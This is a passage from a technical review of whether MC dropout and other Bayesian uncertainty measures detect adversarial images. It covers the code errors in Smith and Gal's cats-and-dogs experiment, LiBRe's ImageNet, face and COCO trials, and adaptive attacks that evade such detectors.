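The LeNets in the MNIST experiments also had dropout only in their later layers, but they had just two convolutional layers before it, and those layers learned their filters with the dropout in place. Smith and Gal's network had 49 convolutional layers before the dropout, and they had originally learned their features without it.

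The width of the layer matters too. Let $c_i$ be the amount that feature $i$ adds to the margin, the difference between the scores of the two classes. At a dropout rate of 0.5, each feature is present on half the passes, so its contribution has a mean of $c_i/2$ and a standard deviation of $|c_i|/2$. Over all the features, and ignoring any constant term,

$$\frac{\text{mean margin}}{\text{standard deviation of the margin}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

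Suppose, for illustration, that $n$ features contribute equally. The ratio is then $\sqrt{n}$, or about 11 for 128 features and 45 for 2,048. Dropout would have to shift the result by that many standard deviations to change the label on a single pass. In a wide layer, the random losses average out, so the passes agree almost perfectly whether the label is right or wrong.

Real contributions differ in sign, because some features favour "cat" and others "dog". Opposing contributions partly cancel in the mean but not in the standard deviation, which raises the relative noise. If 55% of 2,048 equally strong features favour one class and 45% the other, the ratio of mean to standard deviation falls from 45 to about 4.5. Even then, only about three passes in a million would change the label, although the class probabilities could still vary. Unequal contributions raise the relative noise further,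 since a few large ones can dominate the sum.

The formula also shows that this kind of dropout is a poor measure of distance from the training data. If an attack doubles every feature, the mean margin and its standard deviation both double, so their ratio stays the same and the passes are no more likely to disagree about the label. The scores are larger, though, so each pass becomes more confident. When the ratio is already high, mutual information therefore falls as the features move further from the training data.

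Smith and Gal noticed that averaging the dropout passes gave lower accuracy than a single pass with dropout off. They called this a quirk of the model and suggested that the dropout rate was too high because only some of the features were relevant to cats and dogs. Another possible explanation is a coding error. Feng and colleagues print an extract of the code in which the setting that should remove the ResNet's original output layer is the word "False" in quotation marks. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the original layer probably stayed in place. Feng and colleagues do not comment on this.

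If the layer did stay, dropout acted on the network's probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of on 2,048 features. A clear photograph of a tabby cat might have a probability of 0.9 for "tabby" and 0.01 for each of ten other kinds of cat. If each probability counts equally towards "cat", the ratio in the formula is only about 1.1. Dropout would remove the most important input on half the passes, which could easily reduce accuracy. Much of the measured uncertainty on ordinary photographs would then come from randomly dropping that one input.

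### A second test on cats and dogs

In a 2018 paper, Gal and Smith tested the detector on ASIRRA again, in the VGG13 experiment described earlier. They placed Concrete dropout, which learns its dropout rates during training, before every convolution. When only successful attacks were counted, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61 for the single network and from 0.77 to 0.74 for the ensemble.

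The single VGG13 did no better than the ResNet had done against the two iterative attacks, even though random convolutional layers should make misleading features easier to notice. The two tests are hard to compare, however. The budget for the VGG13 was 0.2, which equals about 51 brightness levels if the pixel scale ran from 0 to 1, as it did in the paper's MNIST experiments. That would be five times the largest budget for the ResNet. The paper is also inconsistent about the attack, which is the fast gradient method in the text but the momentum method in the caption of the results table.

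Gal and Smith wrote that stronger attacks fooled the VGG13, whereas ResNet-50 networks with dropout seemed more robust. Their evidence for the ResNet-50's robustness was the earlier experiment, in which the iterative attacks had changed at least 90% of the labels with dropout on. They left the effect of network architecture for future research.

### Three errors in the code

Feng and colleagues re-examined the ResNet experiment as part of a wider check of claims that Bayesian networks resist attack. Smith and Gal had made their code public, which brought three errors to light: one in the batch normalisation, one in the noisy photographs and one in the attacks.

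During training, batch normalisation normalises each feature using the average and spread of the current batch of images. After training, it should use fixed values instead. Smith and Gal's code put the whole network in training mode during the test. This kept dropout on, as they intended, but also made batch normalisation depend on the current batch.

As a result, the prediction for a photograph depended on the other photographs processed with it. Suppose a feature has the value 3 and its standard deviation across the batch is 1. Its normalised value is 1 if the batch average is 2, but −1 if the average is 4. Smith and Gal evaluated the clean, noisy and adversarial photographs in separate groups, so each group's shared statistics could have helped to tell the groups apart. A real detector would receive a mixture of images and would not have this advantage.

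The code shifted the photographs' pixel values, originally between 0 and 255, to centre them near zero. After adding noise, it mistakenly limited every value to between 0 and 1. Almost all values became exactly 0 or 1, which are only one brightness level apart, so the network received noisy photographs that were nearly flat and nearly identical.

Feng and colleagues report that the dropout passes agreed closely on these ruined images, so their mutual information was very low. The detector therefore accepted them and rejected the clean and adversarial photographs. Accepting the noisy images raised the AUROC because they counted as non-adversarial, but they were too damaged to test how the detector would react to ordinary noise.

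If the test used equal numbers of clean and noisy photographs, the overall AUROC of 0.728 is the average of the AUROC against the clean ones and the AUROC against the noisy ones. If every adversarial photograph scored above every noisy one, the AUROC would be 1 against noisy photographs and 0.456 against clean ones, slightly worse than guessing. The detector would do worse than chance on clean photographs if its AUROC against noisy ones was above 0.956. Smith and Gal did not report the two figures separately, so the true values are unknown.

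The same reasoning applies to predictive entropy, whose average AUROC of 0.071 means that it was at most 0.142 against each group. The ruined images must therefore have had high predictive entropy but low mutual information, which means that the passes agreed on an uncertain answer. Ambiguous cats and dogs may not be the only cause of the pattern that Smith and Gal attributed to the dataset. The ruined images could explain part of it, but not all, because the clean photographs must also usually have had higher entropy than the adversarial ones.

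**Double softmax.** The softmax function turns a network's class scores into probabilities. Smith and Gal's network already ended with a softmax, but the attack library they used, CleverHans, was written to take raw scores and applied a second one. With two classes, this turns even a fully confident prediction of (1, 0) into (0.731, 0.269). Feng and colleagues argue that this flattening weakens the attack, and they found the same mistake in all the earlier code they examined.

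In this experiment, the second softmax may have mattered less than the other two errors. The attacks moved each pixel according to the sign of a gradient. With two classes, and an attack on either a single pass or the average prediction, the second softmax changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, so the attack goes in the same direction unless the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. With three or more classes, the second softmax can also change the direction.

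The first two errors also interacted. Feng and colleagues found that correcting only the batch normalisation strengthened the effect of the ruined noisy images, which would have made the detection method look even better on the ROC curve.

### Results after the corrections

Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and repeated the test with a budget of 10. They did not publish a corrected AUROC to compare with the original 0.708 for that budget, but they plotted selective accuracy, the measure their MNIST scores are based on. If uncertainty reveals the attacks, then as the detector rejects more of the most uncertain images, accuracy on the rest should rise.

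Under a ten-step version of projected gradient descent, used in place of the original iterative attack, the curve was roughly flat or falling. A flat curve means that the detector removes correct and incorrect predictions in equal proportion, as random rejection would. In the simplest case, where the network classifies every clean image correctly and every adversarial one wrongly, a flat curve corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.5 and a falling curve to one below 0.5, because the detector then rejects more clean images than adversarial ones.

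The equivalence is only approximate when some attacks fail. Selective accuracy counts a failed attack as a correct prediction, whereas Smith and Gal's main AUROC counted it as an adversarial image that the detector should reject. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Smith and Gal's results against the iterative attacks barely changed when they left out the failed attacks.

Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy in the corrected test, so the central contrast in the original result disappeared. In the original test, mutual information worked, while entropy ranked the photographs almost backwards. Feng and colleagues did not report the effect of each correction separately, so it is unclear how much of the original signal came from the batch statistics and how much from the noisy images.

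Feng and colleagues then tried stronger attacks. A 40-step version of projected gradient descent, which used ten dropout passes to compute each gradient, made the detector reject clean photographs even more often. The gradients shrank during this attack, so the researchers designed another that began with dropout off. Once it had found an image that fooled the ordinary network, it ran 40 more steps to reduce the dropout network's uncertainty. This adaptive attack cut accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector. However, the detector had already failed against the ten-step attack, which was not designed to evade it.

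The corrected experiment therefore does not support the claim that dropout uncertainty works on photographs with a ResNet. It is weaker evidence about whether a better design could succeed, because it still applied dropout only after the convolutional layers. But the placement of dropout is unlikely to fully explain the failure. Feng and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with dropout after every activation function, and on CIFAR-10 its uncertainty did not reveal projected gradient descent attacks.

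## Detection trials on ImageNet, faces and other photographs

The corrected test on cats and dogs found no usable signal, but other groups have reported much better results on realistic images, some of them with ordinary MC dropout. The highest scores come from *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which compared a new detector with MC dropout and several other methods on ImageNet, using a 50-layer ResNet. The new detector, Lightweight Bayesian Refinement (LiBRe), had an AUROC of at least 0.98 against all ten attacks. MC dropout did slightly better against six of them but was close to chance against three.

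### How LiBRe works

LiBRe starts with a network that has already been through ordinary training and adds uncertainty to its last block of layers:

1. The computer makes 20 copies of the block, all with the same trained weights. The earlier layers remain as they were.
2. The whole network trains for six more passes through ImageNet. Each training photograph goes to one copy, chosen at random, so the copies learn from different photographs and drift apart.
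3. During this training, the network also receives noisy photographs, and the loss rewards the copies for disagreeing about them.
4. At test time, a photograph goes through the early layers once and then through all 20 copies. The detector measures how much their outputs differ.

Deng and colleagues preferred copies to dropout because they expected dropout to cover only one mode of the posterior, the same weakness that Smith and Gal described. However, LiBRe's copies all start from one solution, unlike the networks of a standard ensemble, so the random assignment of photographs has to make them differ.

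The score is the variance of the features $z_t$ that the $T$ copies produce, added up over all the features:

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|z_t-\bar z\|^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average over the copies. The formula does not use class probabilities, so it also works for tasks that don't end in a simple classification, such as face recognition.

The third step adds independent random noise to every pixel value, up to a limit that varies between 8 and 32 brightness levels. Two randomly chosen copies process the noisy photograph, and training pushes their outputs apart until the squared distance reaches 0.5. Deng and colleagues chose 0.5 because clean photographs usually had a feature variance below that value.

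They argue that random noise covers every kind of attack, since the noise could produce any permitted change to the pixels. This is true in principle, but a photograph has so many pixel values that random noise will almost never point in the direction an attacker would choose. A network trained on the noise can learn to react to disturbed pixels in general, but not specifically to attacks.

The extra training did not reduce accuracy. LiBRe classified 76.19% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 76.13% for the original network and 74.86% for a dropout network trained from scratch.

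### Results on ImageNet

All the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, and the iterative ones took 20 steps of one level. The attacker used the average prediction of 20 samples from the Bayesian network but did not try to evade the detector. Two of the attacks are new here. The diverse inputs method randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient, and the translation-invariant method smooths the gradient.

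Deng and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, which they built on a 152-layer ResNet and used on the other networks. The table gives the AUROCs. MC dropout and LiBRe both use feature variance as the score.

| Attack | Kernel density | MC dropout | LiBRe | MC dropout, transferred attack | LiBRe, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.639 | 0.607 | 1.000 | – | – |
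| Fast gradient, $L_2$ | 0.633 | 0.577 | 0.995 | – | – |
| Diverse inputs | 0.624 | 0.628 | 1.000 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Basic iterative | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Basic iterative, $L_2$ | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | – | – |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.660 | 1.000 |
| Projected gradient descent, $L_2$ | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.993 | – | – |
| Momentum | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
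| Translation-invariant | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.695 | 0.982 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.985 | – | – |

Deng and colleagues judge the detectors by their worst result, because an attacker can choose the attack. LiBRe's worst result is 0.983, far above MC dropout's 0.577.

MC dropout detected projected gradient descent perfectly here, which is surprising because the same attack defeated it on MNIST and on the corrected cats and dogs, and this dataset is much harder. On transferred attacks, its AUROC fell to 0.660. MC dropout evidently responds to something that an iterative attack does to the particular network used to create the attack.

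Kernel density, which involves no randomness, was near-perfect against the same seven attacks as MC dropout and weak against the same three, although it had the advantage of training on examples of each attack. This suggests that the seven attacks leave the features in an unusual state, which a detector can identify without dropout.

### Variance in the features or in the probabilities

MC dropout succeeded on ImageNet because of the choice of score. Most earlier detectors measured variation in the class probabilities, or softmax variance. When Deng and colleagues used that score instead, the results against the strongest attacks reversed.

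| Method and score | Fast gradient sign | Carlini-Wagner | Projected gradient descent | Diverse inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, feature variance | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.628 |
| MC dropout, softmax variance | 0.759 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.752 |
| LiBRe, feature variance | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| LiBRe, softmax variance | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 | 0.650 |

Images made by projected gradient descent had *lower* softmax variance than clean photographs in about 95% of pairs. The ImageNet result is therefore consistent with the work of Feng and colleagues on the detector as originally proposed.

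Deng and colleagues explain the difference between the scores by arguing that the conversion to class probabilities discards information that is irrelevant to the class but useful for measuring uncertainty. Another possibility is that feature variance mainly measures the size of the features. If dropout removes a unit at rate $r$ and scales up the units that remain to compensate, a unit with output $a$ has a variance of

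$$a^2\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Doubling the output quadruples the variance, whether or not the network is uncertain. Suppose the gap between two classes' scores is 3 on half the passes and 5 on the other half. If an attack doubles all the features, the gap becomes 6 or 10. The variance of the gap rises from 1 to 4, while the softmax variance falls by a factor of about 280, because the softmax probabilities are close to 0 or 1 on every pass.

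An iterative attack can use its many steps to push one network's features to extreme values. A one-step attack, or an attack built on another network, is less able to do this, and both kinds were among the attacks that MC dropout missed. The size explanation also fits another method in the trial, which gave each weight in the last few layers its own Gaussian distribution, because the feature variance of such a layer also grows with the square of its inputs. This method had an AUROC of 0.996 against the momentum attack but 0.029 against the one-step fast gradient sign method, whose images nearly always had less feature variance than clean ones.

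None of this proves that feature size is the cause. A simple check would be to run the network once with dropout off and use the length of the feature vector as the score. If that worked equally well, the dropout passes would be unnecessary.

### What training on noise contributes

The noise training accounts for most of LiBRe's advantage against one-step attacks. Deng and colleagues added it to the two methods that use Gaussian weights, one in the last layers and the other throughout the network. The table gives the AUROCs before and after.

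| Method | Fast gradient sign | Carlini-Wagner | Projected gradient descent | Diverse inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights in the last layers | 0.029 | 0.738 | 0.943 | 0.021 |
| The same, trained on noise | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Gaussian weights throughout | 0.102 | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.298 |
| The same, trained on noise | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| LiBRe | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

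Noise training raised the first method's score against the fast gradient sign method from 0.029 to 0.990, leaving a gap of only 0.010 for LiBRe's copies to close. The remaining gap against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.064, so the copies may help somewhat there.

There is no matching test of LiBRe without the noise, so it is unknown how well the copies would work alone. The noise was not enough by itself. When Deng and colleagues assigned each batch of photographs to one copy, instead of assigning photographs individually, the AUROC against the fast gradient sign method fell from 1.000 to 0.433. They attribute the drop to noisier gradients in the layers that all the copies share.

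LiBRe is trained directly to produce disagreement on disturbed images, so its success is weak support for the theory that Bayesian uncertainty rises on adversarial images because there is little training data near them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this training moves the result slightly away from the true posterior, but defend it as a correction that adversarial detection needs.

The pixel changes in the test were also similar in size to those in training. Random noise with a limit of 8 to 32 levels changes pixels by a root-mean-square of about 5 to 18 levels, and the fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by 16. An attack limited to 2 or 4 levels would fall below this range and could well be harder to detect.

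Another problem is that LiBRe is trained to be uncertain about images with random noise, even if nobody has attacked them. It might therefore mistake a grainy photograph taken in poor light for an attack. Feinman and colleagues, like Smith and Gal, required their detectors to accept noisy images. Deng and colleagues compare attacks only with normal photographs, so their AUROCs do not measure this kind of error.

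LiBRe also detected an attack that estimates gradients from the network's output scores, with an AUROC of 0.969. Its main weakness was against attackers who knew about it. When Deng and colleagues changed projected gradient descent to also reduce the feature variance, the AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.221.

### Faces and objects

The second trial used face recognition, where the people in the test photographs need not appear in the training data. The network turns each face into a list of features, and the system decides that two photographs show the same person if their features are close. The attacks altered one photograph in a matching pair to move its features away from the other's.

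Deng and colleagues trained a 50-layer network of the ResNet family on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of face photographs. They tried three loss functions and tested on several standard face collections. LiBRe's average AUROC was at least 0.998 in every case.

MC dropout again scored 1.000 against the basic iterative, momentum and translation-invariant methods and projected gradient descent. As on ImageNet, it scored lower against the fast gradient sign method (0.79 to 0.89), diverse inputs (0.75 to 0.91) and the $L_2$ version of the fast gradient method (0.66 to 0.86). These scores are much better than those on ImageNet, but the test was easier for dropout because the attacker never optimised against the random network that the detector used. To save memory, the attacks on the dropout network used its features with dropout off, and only the detector ran 20 passes with dropout on.

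The third trial used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the small version of YOLOv5, a network that finds and labels objects. LiBRe made copies of the three parts of the network that produce its final features. Its AUROC was between 0.936 and 0.972 for four attacks that tried to make the network misplace or mislabel objects. With LiBRe, the network's mean average precision, a standard measure of object detection, fell slightly from 0.559 to 0.545. This trial had no MC dropout baseline.

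### Choosing which units to drop

Ordinary dropout ignores how important each unit is to the image, which makes the network more uncertain about clean photographs than it needs to be. In *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) instead chose a separate dropout probability for each unit and each image to minimize the uncertainty. They hoped that uncertainty would then be low for clean images but stay high for adversarial ones, which they expected to be less stable, so they treated images with high remaining uncertainty as suspicious.

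The image first goes through the full network, which gives the output $x_i$ of each unit in a layer. The computer then makes $C$ random draws from the layer, with replacement, and picks unit $i$ with probability $p_i$ each time. It keeps every unit it has drawn at least once. The probability of keeping unit $i$ is

$$\pi_i = 1-(1-p_i)^C$$

Kept outputs are divided by $\pi_i$, so the average output does not change. Sheikholeslami and colleagues show that the variance this adds to the next layer is at most a constant times

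$$\sum_i x_i^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right)$$

They choose the $p_i$ that minimise this sum. When $C$ is small, this means picking units roughly in proportion to the size of their outputs.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, with outputs of 9 and 1, and a single draw is made. With equal probabilities, the sum is 81 + 1 = 82. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 9 + 9 = 18, so keeping the strong unit most of the time removes nearly four-fifths of the variance.

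Sheikholeslami and colleagues tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer ResNet on photographs of cats and dogs at 224 × 224 pixels. The larger network had been trained on ImageNet, and its new output layer took the 1,000 ImageNet class outputs as inputs. The detector calculated mutual information over 20 passes. They counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The first column of the table gives the attack budget in brightness levels, and the other columns give AUROCs.

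| Attack and budget | CIFAR-10, uniform dropout | CIFAR-10, chosen probabilities | Cats and dogs, uniform dropout | Cats and dogs, chosen probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, 10 | 0.770 | 0.819 | 0.701 | 0.735 |
| Fast gradient, 20 | 0.810 | 0.887 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| Basic iterative, 10 | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.601 | 0.714 |
| Basic iterative, 20 | 0.680 | 0.656 | 0.596 | 0.707 |
| Momentum, 10 | 0.696 | 0.744 | 0.636 | 0.721 |
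| Momentum, 20 | 0.765 | 0.810 | 0.737 | 0.785 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.788 | 0.816 | 0.631 | 0.716 |
| All attacks together | 0.717 | 0.760 | 0.661 | 0.704 |

Choosing the probabilities helped against every attack except the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10, but the gains were mostly modest, and neither version is close to a usable detector. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.661 would mean catching about 4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.704 would mean catching about 6%.

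Uniform dropout performed worse on the photographs than on CIFAR-10 in all but one row. This is one of the few comparisons between small images and realistic ones by a single group using the same procedure. The networks and the number of classes also differed, so image size may not explain the worse results.

The rows for single attacks make the detector look better than it would in practice, because Sheikholeslami and colleagues chose the dropout rate and position separately for each attack, using validation images. A defender would not usually know which attack to prepare for. The last row is more realistic because it uses one setting for all the attacks.

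Some of the attacks on the photographs were also weak. The Carlini-Wagner attack, limited to 20 steps, left the network 69% accurate, down from 94.5%. The basic iterative method took ten steps of 1.5 levels each, 15 in total, so it could not use all of a 20-level budget. This probably explains why doubling its budget made so little difference.

The trial also tested where to put dropout. Against the mixture of attacks, uniform dropout worked best at the very end of both networks, with a rate of 0.1. The chosen probabilities worked best earlier, in the fourth of five blocks on CIFAR-10 and the second of six on the photographs. Moving uniform dropout into the convolutional layers is therefore not enough to fix the detector, at least in a network trained without dropout there.

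Sheikholeslami and colleagues ran one adaptive test on the cat and dog images, in which the attacker also tried to lower the variance of the predictions. The AUROC changed only slightly and fewer attacks succeeded, but the attack was a version of the one-step method, the easiest kind to resist.

### Which uncertainty to measure

Schweighofer and colleagues compared many uncertainty measures on adversarial images, using the same ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks as in their tests on unfamiliar datasets. They attacked one of the ten networks with a budget of 8 levels and kept only the attacks that fooled it. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, all at 32 × 32 pixels. The trial is relevant to photographs because of its range of classes, up to 200 in Tiny-ImageNet, but not its image size.

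The best measure depended on the attack. Measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty worked best against the fast gradient sign method, while epistemic measures worked best against projected gradient descent. The entropy of the attacked network by itself did worse than chance, because the attack had made this network more confident than it was on clean images.

The decision boundary is again a plausible explanation. A one-step attack often leaves an image near it, where all ten networks are unsure. Projected gradient descent makes the attacked network confident in the wrong class, but the other nine may still recognise the image. Suppose that, with two classes, nine networks give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the attacked one gives it 0.01. Expected entropy is 0.056 nats, the same as if all ten gave 0.99, but mutual information rises from zero to 0.286 nats.

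The networks disagree in this example only because nine of them were not part of the attack. Schweighofer and colleagues expected similar results from an attack on the average prediction, since adversarial images often transfer between similar networks. But an attack that transferred perfectly would leave no disagreement to detect. The MC dropout passes share one set of trained weights, so an attack on a dropout network is more likely to fool all of them.

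Schweighofer and colleagues also tried the reverse rule against projected gradient descent, rejecting the images with the lowest uncertainty. With this rule, the entropy of the attacked network was the best score. They did not recommend the rule as a defence because an attacker could evade it, as with the reversed detectors on CIFAR-10 and on cats and dogs.

They did not test MC dropout on adversarial images, but their results on other tasks cast some doubt on what the extra passes add. In one task, they ranked predictions by uncertainty and kept the most certain ones. Accuracy, averaged over keeping from half to all of the images, was 86.97% when they ranked by the entropy of one pass with dropout off, 86.56% with the entropy of the averaged dropout passes, 85.40% with mutual information, and 78.75% with random ranking. They suggest that dropout explores only networks close to the original,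 and that the original network's entropy is already a good guide to uncertainty.

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, reached a related conclusion on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Several MC dropout measures rose with attack strength, but only in the range where the attack was beginning to change the prediction. When the network remained confident, measuring how close the image's last-layer features were to those of its predicted class worked better. One of their measures, new to this problem, divides epistemic by aleatoric uncertainty to lower the scores of inherently ambiguous images. They found that no single measure worked in all conditions and recommended combining them, as Feinman and colleagues had done with dropout and density.

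### The trials side by side

For the iterative attack in this table, Deng and colleagues used projected gradient descent, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues used the basic iterative method. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method throughout.

| Trial | Images and network | Budget | One-step AUROC | Iterative AUROC | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, MC dropout, feature variance | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16 | 0.607 | 1.000 | no |
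| Deng and colleagues, MC dropout, softmax variance | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16 | 0.759 | 0.049 | no |
| Deng and colleagues, LiBRe | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.994 | yes, AUROC 0.221 for the iterative attack |
| Deng and colleagues, MC dropout, feature variance | faces, 50-layer ResNet variant | 16 | 0.79–0.89 | 1.000 | no |
| Deng and colleagues, LiBRe | COCO, YOLOv5 | 16 | 0.957 | 0.972 | no |
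| Sheikholeslami and colleagues, uniform dropout | cats and dogs, ResNet-34 | 10 | 0.701 | 0.601 | one-step only |
| Sheikholeslami and colleagues, chosen probabilities | cats and dogs, ResNet-34 | 10 | 0.735 | 0.714 | one-step only |

The two MC dropout results that use class probabilities still differ widely for the iterative attack, at 0.049 on ImageNet and 0.601 on cats and dogs. The ImageNet attack was stronger, with up to 16 levels of change instead of 10, which gave it more room to make the wrong label stable. Sheikholeslami and colleagues also selected the dropout settings that worked best against their attack. They used mutual information instead of softmax variance, and the two scores can rank images differently. Running both scores on the same network while increasing the number of attack steps would show which difference matters most.

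## Attacks that take the detector into account

LiBRe failed on ImageNet once the attacker also tried to lower its uncertainty score, and most of the other trials on photographs did not include such an attacker. Researchers publish how their detectors work, so anyone who wants an altered image accepted can build a copy of the detector and test images against it. Good results against oblivious attacks, which ignore the detector, apply only to attackers who have not done this.

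### What the altered image has to do

Each dropout pass switches off a random set of units, called a mask. An oblivious attack has to fool only the network with every unit on. To get past the detector as well, the altered image has to fool the network under nearly every mask, so that the passes agree on the wrong label. The attacker doesn't need to know which masks the detector will draw, because an image that fools the network under nearly all masks will almost certainly fool it under the ones drawn.

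The detector that Carlini and Wagner tested on MNIST shows roughly how many masks "nearly every" means. It made 30 passes and rejected a digit if the variances of the class probabilities summed to more than 0.02. Suppose that every pass is fully confident and that one of the 30 predicts a different class from the rest. The variances then sum to 2 × (1/30) × (29/30), or about 0.064, so one differing pass is enough for rejection. To have a 90% chance that all 30 passes agree, an image must fool the network under about 99.65% of all masks. Real passes are often less confident, which makes the requirement less strict, but meeting it is still much harder than fooling one network.

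The attack is possible because all the masks act on the same trained weights and, if dropout comes only near the end of the network, on the same features.

Carlini and Wagner first treated a detection as an extra class for the attack to avoid. This method had worked against other detectors, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the images. The uncertainty score is calculated from class probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so the attack could not balance a low score against a small change to the image. When they instead required the wrong label under many dropout masks, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed fairly robust. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust unless the researchers also find out why the attack failed.

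### Visible on digits, invisible on photographs

Carlini and Wagner compared detectors by the average $L_2$ change that a successful adaptive attack required, because an attacker who may change the image enough can evade almost any detector.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| extra class for adversarial images | 2.26 | under 5% more than with no detector |
| second network that examines the image | 2.31 | under 5% more than with no detector |
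| second network that examines a ResNet's inner layer | not tested | 0.227 |
| kernel density | 3.81 | already failed against oblivious attacks |
| dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, dropout raised the required change by 80%, to 3.68. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 34 of the 255 brightness levels, up from 19, and Carlini and Wagner judged that people would begin to notice it. They report that the change grew about fivefold on CIFAR-10, to 1.1, but that is about six and a half times the 0.169 they give for the undefended ResNet. A change of 1.1 is only about 5 levels per pixel value, and they could not see it in the pictures.

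Dropout thus gave CIFAR-10 the larger relative protection but still failed there, because attacks on the undefended network needed so little distortion. Fooling an undefended MNIST network already takes fairly large changes, so a modest increase makes them nearly visible. An undefended CIFAR-10 network can be fooled by changes of less than one level, which remain imperceptible even after a fivefold increase. Somebody who tested only on digits could therefore conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the detector also forces attackers to visibly degrade small photographs.

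The contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10 is sharper for kernel density. Evading it on MNIST took slightly more distortion than evading dropout, but on CIFAR-10 it gave no protection even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", because an attacker who has the network's weights gains little over one who has to work with a substitute network. To test this, they trained two MNIST networks on different data, built the adaptive attack on one and tried it on the other. It succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% when they let the average change to the images grow by 15%, to 4.23.

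Adversarial images often transfer from one network to another, which also limits what dropout can achieve. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner suggested that a randomised detector might work if somebody found a way to eliminate transfer, and they called this the most promising direction for research.

### Four kinds of Bayesian network

If dropout fails because it is a crude approximation to Bayesian inference, a better approximation should do better. Besides re-examining Smith and Gal's code, Feng and colleagues ran their own experiments with four methods:

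- HMC, the near-exact sampling method.
- MC dropout, with a rate of 0.1 after every activation function.
- Bayes by Backprop, which gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution.
- Function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits a distribution over the functions a network can compute instead of over its weights.

The MNIST experiments used the network design and budget described earlier. The FashionMNIST experiments used the same design with a budget of 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. The attacker had full access to each network.

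The first main attack used 40 steps of projected gradient descent designed only to cause a wrong label. The second, an adaptive version, added 40 steps to lower the network's uncertainty while keeping the perturbation within the allowed size. In preliminary tests, the adaptive attack worked better than 80 steps aimed at the label alone or at both goals at once.

The score is again the average accuracy on the images that the detector accepts. Feng and colleagues give its limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly as the detector rejects more images. Accuracy follows a curve because the number of remaining images shrinks, so the limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%. Random rejection gives 50%.

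| Dataset and method | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
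| FashionMNIST, function-space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The figures in the first column can exceed 84.7% because the one-step attack often fails, and a failed attack counts as a correct prediction. For example, the function-space network still classified 42% of the attacked digits correctly.

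Dropout failed against projected gradient descent on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, as it had on MNIST. On MNIST, dropout scored slightly higher under the adaptive attack than under the oblivious one, so the extra steps did not help the attacker there. For dropout, the difference between oblivious and adaptive attacks matters less than the earlier successes suggest, because a strong attack on the label lowers the uncertainty even without targeting the detector.

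In the same table, dropout became worse at detecting the one-step attack as the images became harder, from digits to photographs. After allowing for failed attacks, its score was about 87% of the way from random to perfect rejection on MNIST, 60% on FashionMNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10. Dropout showed no such decline against projected gradient descent because it had already failed on digits. The budgets and networks differed between datasets, so these percentages are only a rough comparison.

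In Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, function-space inference, dropout and Bayes by Backprop score within half a percentage point of each other under the adaptive attack, and dropout scores highest under projected gradient descent. These results hardly support their statement that function-space inference withstood strong attacks better than the other two methods on ResNet-18 networks.

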